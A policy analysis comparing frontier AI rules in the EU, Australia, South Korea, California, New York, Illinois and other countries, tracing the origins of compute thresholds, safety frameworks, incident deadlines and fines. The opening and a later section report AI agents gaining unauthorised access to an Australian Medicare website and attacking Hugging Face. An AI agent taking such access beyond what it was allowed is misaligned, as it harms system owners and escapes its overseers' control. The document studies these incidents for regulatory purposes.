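An incident with a foreign model then changed the government's plans. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the company waited a month after discovering the breach and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

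On 10 November Albanese announced mandatory duties for frontier developers and a new regulator to enforce them. So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, lists six standards. Companies would have to:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
- identify and mitigate the major risks of their models;
- tell the government about cybersecurity incidents;
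- allow independent assessment of their models;
- publish and maintain safety and security frameworks;
- adapt as standards and rules change with the technology.

The plan is wider than the September proposal because it covers all frontier AI companies operating in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The government also accepted all 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare breach. One was to consider requiring companies to report misaligned behaviour, which is when an AI acts in ways its developer or user did not intend. Another concerned criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules.

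None of this was law by December 2026. The government still has to create the regulator by legislation, which it intends to introduce in early 2027, although some headlines described the regulator as already established, according to Neely (2026), in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*. ZDNet Korea reported in mid-November that the criteria for which companies the duties would cover, and when they would start, were still to come. Australia has therefore not said whether it will use a compute threshold, or whether any threshold would be the EU's 10^25 operations, the American 10^26 or another number.

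### No named foreign model

No minister named a foreign law as Australia's model in the reported statements from 10 November. Albanese referred to what had happened "in other parts of the world without guardrails or standards", treating other countries as a warning. He also said Australia could become a global leader and influence how others deal with AI (White, *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*).

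The six standards do not settle the question either. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers security controls, risk mitigation and incident reports. The relevant chapter of the Code of Practice is also titled "Safety and Security", but the phrase is too common to prove much. The duty to publish a framework is closer to California's SB 53, and independent assessment resembles the audits in Illinois. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that California's choices in applying SB 53 will affect AI governance around the world, so California is as plausible a source as the EU. A drafter who had read all these laws, or only the companies' published safety policies, could have written the same list.

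The incident that prompted the plan explains it better than any foreign text does. Fischer and Presta found that no AI agent's escape or break-in so far had clearly met the definition of a critical safety incident used in California, New York or Illinois. If Australia copied that definition, OpenAI might still not have to report another breach like the one at Medicare.

The EU's reporting rule might not cover the Medicare breach either. OpenAI reported its agents' attack on Hugging Face to the AI Office, which found the report insufficient and opened an investigation. But Fischer and Presta consider it unclear whether the company had to report the attack, because it caused no death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches, but they are not binding. To be sure of hearing about another breach like Medicare's,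 Australia will have to define reportable incidents more broadly than EU or American state law does.

It is therefore still unclear whether Australia is following the EU, and the bill should provide better evidence. A duty to notify the government when a model passes 10^25 training operations would suggest EU influence, and a $500 million revenue test would suggest California's. OpenAI has said it will work with the government on the legislation. In 2025 it asked California to accept the EU's Code as proof of compliance, and it would have the same commercial reason to ask Australia.

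Anna-Maria Arabia, the chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, doubts that the regulator can be effective unless Australia becomes part of the frontier AI supply chain. She wants the country to attract the computing used for training and sees its copyright licensing arrangements as the first obstacle. But the EU's duties apply wherever a model is trained, and Australia's could too. As in Britain, duties that developers already meet elsewhere would be the least likely to drive them away, which is an argument for copying those duties even if Australian officials don't admire them.

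### Norway, Switzerland, Peru and China

Norway is incorporating the AI Act, including its rules for general-purpose models, into national law because the European Economic Area (EEA) agreement requires it to adopt relevant EU legislation in return for access to the single market. Switzerland, which is outside the EEA, has declined to copy the Act. It plans targeted changes to existing laws, while trying to stay compatible enough with the EU to avoid harming Swiss firms.

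Peru passed a law promoting AI in 2023 and added a decree in September 2025 that sorts uses of AI by risk. CEPA also counted seventeen other AI bills in the country, so Peru was clearly interested in European ideas, but the decree classifies uses rather than frontier models.

China has regulated generative AI services offered to the public since August 2023, a year before the AI Act entered into force. Providers must use lawfully obtained training data and, if their service could influence public opinion, pass a security assessment. These rules are parallel to the EU's and have control of content as a central purpose.

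Some of the entries in this table date from 2025, and later votes or bills could have changed them.

| Country | Latest confirmed status | Duties for general-purpose or frontier models? |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Bill lapsed in January 2025; no replacement by the end of that year | Proposed in 2023, never enacted |
| Brazil | Senate approved the bill in December 2024; lower house still examining it at the end of 2025 | Yes, in the Senate's text |
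| Vietnam | Law in force since March 2026 | None known; risk categories for systems |
| Australia | Plan announced in November 2026; legislation intended for early 2027 | Yes, in the plan |
| Norway | Incorporating the EU's Act as of 2025 | Yes, the EU's own |
| Switzerland | Declined to copy the Act in 2025 | No |
| Peru | Law of 2023 and decree of 2025 | No; risk categories for uses |
| China | Rules in force since August 2023 | Yes, for generative AI services open to the public |

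The table shows more EU influence on risk categories than on model rules. Norway is the only one of the eight known to be adopting Articles 53 and 55 unchanged, and it is doing so because it committed to follow the EU's market rules three decades before those articles were written. Brazil matters more for the forecasts because it has no such obligation.

### The Council of Europe's convention

A government could also take on European AI rules by joining a treaty, most obviously the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe has 46 member states and is not an EU body, but the European Commission negotiated for the EU and wanted the text to fit the AI Act.

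The convention does fit, because it shares several ideas with the AI Act. It takes a risk-based approach to the whole life of an AI system, from design to retirement. Governments must have measures to identify and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must consider whether to ban some uses. Where appropriate, people should be told that they are dealing with an AI system. However, these ideas were already common in international discussions of AI, and both texts base their definition of an AI system on the OECD's.

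The convention leaves out nearly everything specific to the EU's model rules, including the category of general-purpose models, the compute threshold, the summary of training content and the fines. It binds governments, not developers. A government must apply the convention's principles to its own authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, it can either apply the convention's obligations or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". The convention does not cover national defence, and governments can exempt activities that protect national security.

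This flexibility helped attract signatures from countries with very different laws. The EU, Britain, the United States, Israel, Norway and five other European states signed on the first day. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025 and Switzerland in March. But signing does not bind a country to the terms, and by mid-2025 no signatory had ratified the convention. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three by members of the Council of Europe.

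Japan could sign the convention without adding any duties for model developers to its AI promotion law. Switzerland is a clearer example of the treaty's limits, because its government chose to implement the convention instead of copying the AI Act. Ratification does not require a country to adopt anything like Article 53 or Article 55 of the Act, so the treaty cannot have spread the Act's rules for models, although multilateral agreements may have spread some of its principles.

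### What the EU asked of its trading partners

Siegmann and Anderljung thought the EU was unlikely to spread its AI rules by offering or restricting market access, and its recent digital agreements support that view. The EU finished negotiating a digital trade agreement with South Korea in March 2025 and signed one with Singapore that May. Both cover matters such as data transfers, electronic contracts and demands for companies' source code. Neither makes access to the European market conditional on adopting the AI Act's duties for models.

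The EU attaches stronger conditions to closer relationships. Iceland and Liechtenstein have the same EEA obligation as Norway, and countries that want to join the EU, such as Ukraine, Moldova and Albania, must align their laws with the EU's before they become members. The AI Act will spread to some of these countries this way. That is conditionality, but it covers thousands of EU laws, not just the AI Act. It is a poor guide to what will happen in countries such as Brazil or Australia, to which the EU cannot promise membership or anything close to it.

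### What the United States asked of its partners

American pressure worked in the opposite direction and was much more open. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign taxes and rules that burden American technology companies. The accompanying White House fact sheet named the EU's Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act. In August Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries that kept digital taxes or similar rules for technology companies.

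Canada made the clearest concession, on its digital services tax. Trump broke off trade talks over the tax on 27 June 2025, and two days later the Canadian government announced that it would repeal it. Canada's AI bill had already lapsed in January, two weeks before Trump took office, so this pressure cannot explain the bill's failure. The pressure may have made a new AI bill less attractive, but no known American demand concerned one.

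The US government lobbied directly against the EU's rules for models. In April 2025 Bloomberg reported that the American mission to the EU had written to the Commission to object to the draft Code of Practice. The Commission published the Code in July anyway, and the rules for models began to apply on schedule in August. Later that month, the US and the EU committed in a joint statement on trade to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". In the statement, the EU confirmed that it would not introduce network usage fees, which would make large online services pay telecoms companies for carrying their traffic, but it did not promise to change the AI Act. In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change the timetable for models.

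South Korea made a broader promise in a joint fact sheet of 14 November 2025, that its laws on digital services would not discriminate against American companies or put unnecessary barriers in their way. The fact sheet mentions network usage fees and online platform regulation but not the AI framework act, which took effect ten weeks later as planned. Nothing in the fact sheet links Korea's grace period or low fines to American demands, and the National Assembly had set the fines before Trump returned to office.

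In autumn 2025 the United States signed separate technology deals with Britain, Japan and South Korea that included plans to promote AI policies friendly to innovation. The deals are not binding and do not call for any partner to repeal or avoid a particular law. But they put American preferences on AI regulation into written agreements with three governments that the EU might have hoped to influence. The EU's own digital trade agreements did not call for partners to adopt its rules for general-purpose AI models.

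Brazil faced the harshest measures. In July 2025 Trump announced a 50 percent tariff on Brazilian goods, mainly to protest the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro, and ordered an investigation into Brazil's trade practices, including digital trade and electronic payments. He also complained about Brazil's treatment of American social media companies. This pressure gave deputies a new reason to be careful about regulating American developers, but Bill 2338 had already been waiting in the lower house for months, and Brazilian companies had been lobbying against parts of it since before the Senate vote. There is no documented American demand to drop the bill's section on models.

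Britain's delayed bill is still the best evidence that American pressure stopped a law for frontier models, although the US government does not appear to have made a formal demand. British ministers anticipated what it would want, so there is no clause in a trade agreement to show the pressure. Similar caution may have influenced other governments, but their silence about frontier models is not evidence of it, since most had their own reasons to hesitate.

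## Which EU provisions reappear elsewhere, and where they came from

South Korea, California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws that place safety duties on developers of very large models. The table below compares these laws with the EU's rules provision by provision, and each cell outside the EU column starts with a verdict on where the provision came from. The New York column describes the RAISE Act as amended, and parts of the Illinois column follow the May version of SB 315.

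| Provision | EU | South Korea | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 operations | Parallel: 10^26, plus two other conditions | Parallel: 10^26 | Parallel: 10^26 | Parallel: 10^26 |
| Power to designate smaller models | Yes | Rejected: none, though a 2026 bill would add it | Rejected: none | Rejected: none | Rejected: none |
| Safety framework | Required by the Code, with a public summary | Undetermined: risk documents go to the ministry | Parallel: published | Parallel: published | Parallel: published |
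| Outside evaluation | Required by the Code, with exceptions | Rejected: an independent group inside the company is enough | Rejected: developers only disclose whether they used it | Rejected: as in California | Parallel: yearly compliance audit from 2028 |
| Incident deadlines | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Undetermined: 7 days in the 2025 draft notice, 24 hours in the 2026 draft | Undetermined: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Parallel: 72 hours | Parallel: 72 hours |
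| Risks covered | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation, rights | Undetermined: life, safety and fundamental rights | Parallel: weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes, loss of control | Parallel: as in California | Parallel: as in California |
| Training-content summary | Yes | Rejected: none | Undetermined: a separate state law requires something similar | Rejected: none | Rejected: none |
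| Copyright policy | Yes | Rejected: none | Rejected: none | Rejected: none | Rejected: none |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Rejected: 30 million won | Rejected: $1 million | Rejected: $1 million, then $3 million | Rejected: $1 million, then $3 million |

None of the 36 verdicts is "copied", and half are "rejected". This depends partly on the choice of rows, since South Korea's rules for high-impact uses would have counted as "copied" if they had been included. New York and Illinois copied from California rather than the EU.

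### The 10^26 threshold

The higher threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It required companies to tell the federal government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected its weights and how it performed in adversarial tests. The Commerce Department could change the threshold.

The EU's institutions agreed on the 10^25 threshold about six weeks after Biden's order. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the American threshold as a benchmark for the EU's negotiators, who were then working on their own chapter about frontier models. So if either threshold influenced the other, the American one influenced the EU's.

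Outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, above the European threshold but below the American one, which was ten times as high. Biden's order therefore applied mainly to future models, while the EU's top tier also covered some already on sale.

California took its compute threshold, including the wording, from Biden's executive order. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", the same phrase the order used. The EU's Act counts only floating-point operations. Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but its threshold had already appeared in California's vetoed SB 1047 and has since become law in three states.

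### Safety frameworks and the voluntary codes

Safety frameworks began as company policies. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, before any law required one. Governments then wrote similar practices into two voluntary agreements.

The G7 countries published the first, the Hiroshima code of conduct, on the same day as Biden's order. In it, they ask developers of advanced AI to identify and reduce risks before and after release, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, share information about incidents, disclose their risk management policies and secure their models. They also ask developers to protect personal data and intellectual property. The code has no compute threshold, deadlines or fines.

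The Hiroshima code makes the origins of later laws harder to trace. The United States, Japan and the EU had all endorsed it through the G7 by the end of October 2023, and it covers much of what Article 55 of the EU's Act now requires. A later law that requires risk assessment and incident reports could have taken them from the code rather than from the Act.

The second agreement, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, was made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Companies promised to publish safety frameworks defining what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Twenty companies have signed, including South Korea's Samsung and Naver. The National Assembly passed the framework act seven months after the summit, so Korean legislators could have based Article 32 on an agreement their own government had helped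 to negotiate.

SB 53's main duty, to publish a framework, made an existing American industry practice compulsory. In the law's findings, the legislature wrote that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the publication of frameworks as a best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The law also lets a developer meet its duty to report on each new model by including the information in a system card, which the large developers were already publishing.

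The EU's Code of Practice drew on the same company policies, which the Seoul commitments had spread to companies on three continents before the Code or SB 53 existed.

### Incident deadlines and outside evaluation

According to CSIS, the Code of Practice sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

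California's 15-day limit matches the longest of the European deadlines, but it normally applies even when someone has died, and a 24-hour limit applies when a death or serious injury is imminent. A drafter adapting the European scheme would probably have kept more of it. Still, the shared 15-day limit is a reason to leave open whether California borrowed from the EU.

New York's 72 hours have a clearer American history. The law firm ZwillGen lists a 72-hour deadline among the parts of SB 1047 that California left out of SB 53, and New York's bill had the same limit from the beginning. Lawmakers had long used 72 hours for other digital incidents. The GDPR gives companies that long to report a data breach, and so does an American law of 2022 on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. If New York's deadline has a European ancestor, it is the EU's privacy law. (CSIS groups Illinois with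 California's 15 days, but the May text of the Illinois bill gives 72 hours.)

The Code requires developers to have their models evaluated by outsiders, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The EU's Act itself does not require outside evaluation, and companies complained that the Code went beyond it even with these exceptions. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI researcher who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework".

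An auditor in Illinois checks whether a company is complying with the law, which includes following its own framework, whereas an evaluator under the Code tests what a model can do. New York's bill originally required audits too, but its sponsors dropped the requirement because of fierce opposition.

### The argument that the rules evolved together

CSIS argues that these regimes are similar because the American and European rules evolved together between autumn 2023 and 2025, shaped by largely the same people. It concludes that a Brussels effect probably did not cause the similarities.

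Bengio, for example, campaigned for SB 1047 in California and began chairing his group in Brussels shortly after Newsom vetoed it. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was vice-chair of the Code's working group on transparency and also co-wrote the report on frontier AI that Newsom commissioned. Many of the same campaign groups took part on both sides of the Atlantic, some with money from the same donors. Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI also took part on both sides, since few companies can afford to train frontier models.

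The CSIS report's background affects how far readers should trust it. Laura Caroli, who wrote it with Aalok Mehta, now advises the Socialists and Democrats group in the European Parliament, and a European adviser has little to gain from denying the EU credit. But the report also urges Washington to build on the state laws and American readers not to regard them as imported European rules, which is an easier case to make if the rules did not come from Brussels.

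The table fits the argument fairly well. The provisions that reappear most often, such as published frameworks and risk assessments, are those that companies had already adopted or promised to adopt. None of the four laws includes the provisions that originated in the EU, such as the copyright policy and the fines based on turnover. If the other legislatures had worked from the EU's text, at least one of these provisions would probably appear in their laws.

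But the argument is hard to disprove. If everyone influenced everyone, almost any pattern of similarities would fit, including one in which most of the influence came from the EU. The argument also provides little evidence about South Korea, because CSIS compared six American state bills, the Code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal from Anthropic, and named no expert who worked on both the Korean act and any of those documents.

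### The best case for EU influence

Some people credit the EU with inspiring California's SB 53. In *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*, Fine writes that California "once again followed suit" after the EU, as it had on privacy. But the article's detailed comparison finds that the two laws have little in common beyond being governance frameworks, so the claim rests mostly on the EU's law having come first.

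The case for EU influence is stronger if it starts in June 2023, before Anthropic published its policy and Biden issued his order. That month the European Parliament voted for duties on developers of foundation models, including reducing foreseeable risks and publishing a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. The EU was also the first to make such duties binding, in August 2025. Until then, a developer that broke its own safety framework risked mainly its reputation. The EU showed that a legislature could turn these promises into law without driving the major American developers out of its market, and California acted eight weeks after the duties took effect.

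The experts may also have carried European ideas with them. Bommasani worked on the Code and the California report in the same period, and the report cites several features of the EU's Act.

The report mentioned the EU's criteria for identifying risky models by something other than compute, but SB 53 uses compute and the developer's revenue. The report also mentioned the EU's scientific panel, but SB 53 gives the advisory role to a state department. SB 53 does include whistleblower protection, another EU feature mentioned in the report, but SB 1047 had already contained such protection in 2024. Bommasani could have brought ideas from Brussels to Sacramento, but few of them reached the statute. Bengio supported the Californian bill before his involvement with the EU.

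SB 1047 also weakens the argument that the EU led the way, because California was willing to regulate without a European example. Its legislature passed the bill in August 2024, a year before the EU's duties for models applied. The bill went much further than the EU's rules and would even have placed duties on the operators of computing clusters. Experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome.

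The EU may still have helped SB 53 pass sooner and with less resistance, because developers that had just signed the Code had less to lose from a lighter law in California. The companies' behaviour only partly supports this. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the Code, but Anthropic backed SB 53 while OpenAI lobbied against it. Even if the EU's example did help the bill pass, it would have influenced whether California legislated, and the provisions would still have come from elsewhere.

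### A model between the two thresholds

Suppose a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, which falls between the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds. The ten thousand chips from the earlier examples would need about 58 days for this.

The model used five times the compute needed for the EU's top tier, so it is presumed to be a systemic-risk model and Article 55 applies. If the developer neglects its duties, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of turnover, or $300 million.

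In South Korea, Article 32 does not apply to the same model because it was trained with half the compute required. It is not a frontier model in California, New York or Illinois either. The developer's revenue is 20 times the $500 million that makes a company "large" in those states, but revenue counts only if the developer has trained a frontier model. If this is the developer's biggest model, it has no obligations under California's SB 53.

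Many important models fall between the EU and American thresholds. CSIS cites a May 2026 count by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute. Epoch found three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. On those estimates, the EU's threshold covered about six times as many models as the American one.

Anthropic has since confirmed that the gap includes some of the most capable models in the world. On 4 December 2026, its chief science officer published data on how the company's models had improved, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes this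 to rapid progress in algorithms and considers compute an insufficient measure of what a model can do.

California counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts) as well as the original training run. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification on X that Anthropic's figure includes this later training, so it can fairly be compared with California's threshold. The EU's total for the same model could be somewhat higher, since the Commission also counts operations used to generate synthetic training data that is not public.

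The word "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the same post, notes that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more without contradicting the statement. One model above the threshold is enough to make Anthropic a large frontier developer in California, and the company has published a framework for SB 53.

However, that status does not bring the company's smaller models under the law. The framework and the reports that accompany new releases have to cover only the developer's frontier models. If a Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations caused a disaster, SB 53 would encourage but not require Anthropic to report it. In the EU, that model would be in the top tier regardless of what else the company had built.

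Anthropic seems to want a lower threshold in America. In October 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacked a federal safety bill that Anthropic had drafted and was circulating in Congress. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft treats models above 10^25 operations as frontier models, and Sacks argued that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

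The draft American bill uses the EU's number, which is one of the more interesting hints of European influence, but only a hint. A company whose leading models mostly fall below 10^26 has an obvious reason to think that figure too high, wherever it gets its alternative. Anthropic would also gain commercially, since it already has to comply at 10^25 in Europe and some of its smaller American rivals may not. Whether the draft's figure came from the EU is undetermined, and no legislature has adopted the draft.

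Almada warned in 2025 that laws built on the same concepts could become a "regulatory monoculture", in which one technological change weakens all of them together. Compute thresholds, for example, become less effective as algorithms improve, because developers need fewer operations to reach a given level of ability. Dangerous models can then fall below the thresholds in South Korea, California and eventually the EU. The EU is better prepared because its threshold is lower and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it.

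### What only the EU has, and why others left it out

Of the five laws, only the EU's places duties on developers of ordinary general-purpose models, requires a copyright policy and ties fines to worldwide turnover. It is also the only one that names large-scale manipulation as a risk that developers of the largest models must assess, and that lets a regulator extend those developers' duties to smaller models.

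SB 53 doesn't require a training summary like the EU's, but another California law requires something similar. The official digest of SB 53, in Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), describes that law, which requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data on their websites. It covers systems released since 2022 and gave developers until January 2026 to comply. The existing law is a simpler explanation for the omission from SB 53 than a decision to reject the EU's rule. California passed it in 2024, after the EU had agreed on its own summary, so the state could have borrowed the idea, but the digest doesn't include its origin.

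The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) documented several of the other omissions in its list of changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". One change removed foundation models below the compute threshold, the closest thing in the bill to the EU's lower tier. Another merged a separate definition of dangerous capabilities into the definition of catastrophic risk, which concerns mass casualties and very large property damage. That left no obvious place for harms such as manipulation, though the committee did not give this as its reason.

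The opposition came largely from the technology industry. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by technology companies weakened the law. The committee said it added a revenue test in July to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. SB 53 never included fines based on turnover.

No American or Korean lawmaker is known to have explained the absence of a copyright policy. The likely reason in the United States is that copyright is federal law, which leaves states little room to write their own rules. The EU's duty also depends on a right to reserve works from data mining, which comes from a 2019 European directive and has no American equivalent. South Korea's legislators could have written such a duty into national law. Their wish to help domestic developers may explain both the omission and the low fines, but that is an inference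 from the rest of the act.

SB 53's lack of a designation power is harder to reconcile with what California's leaders said they wanted. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because it overlooked small but dangerous models, which the EU deals with by letting the Commission designate them. SB 53 also adds a revenue test, which narrows the law further.

An earlier version of SB 53 came close to the EU's procedure. Under a clause quoted by CSIS, if the attorney general found that smaller developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, he or she would have reported this to the legislature with a proposal, and the law would have covered those developers only if the legislature agreed. CSIS calls this slower than the EU's procedure but more democratic. Legislators later dropped the clause, but wrote in the law's findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and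 that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on the state law's definitions by 1 January 2027, less than a month after Kaplan's figures appeared. It must consider thresholds in international standards and federal law, and follow a federal definition where that suits the state law's purposes. Other countries' laws are not among the things it must consider, so it may look at the EU's 10^25 threshold but doesn't have to.
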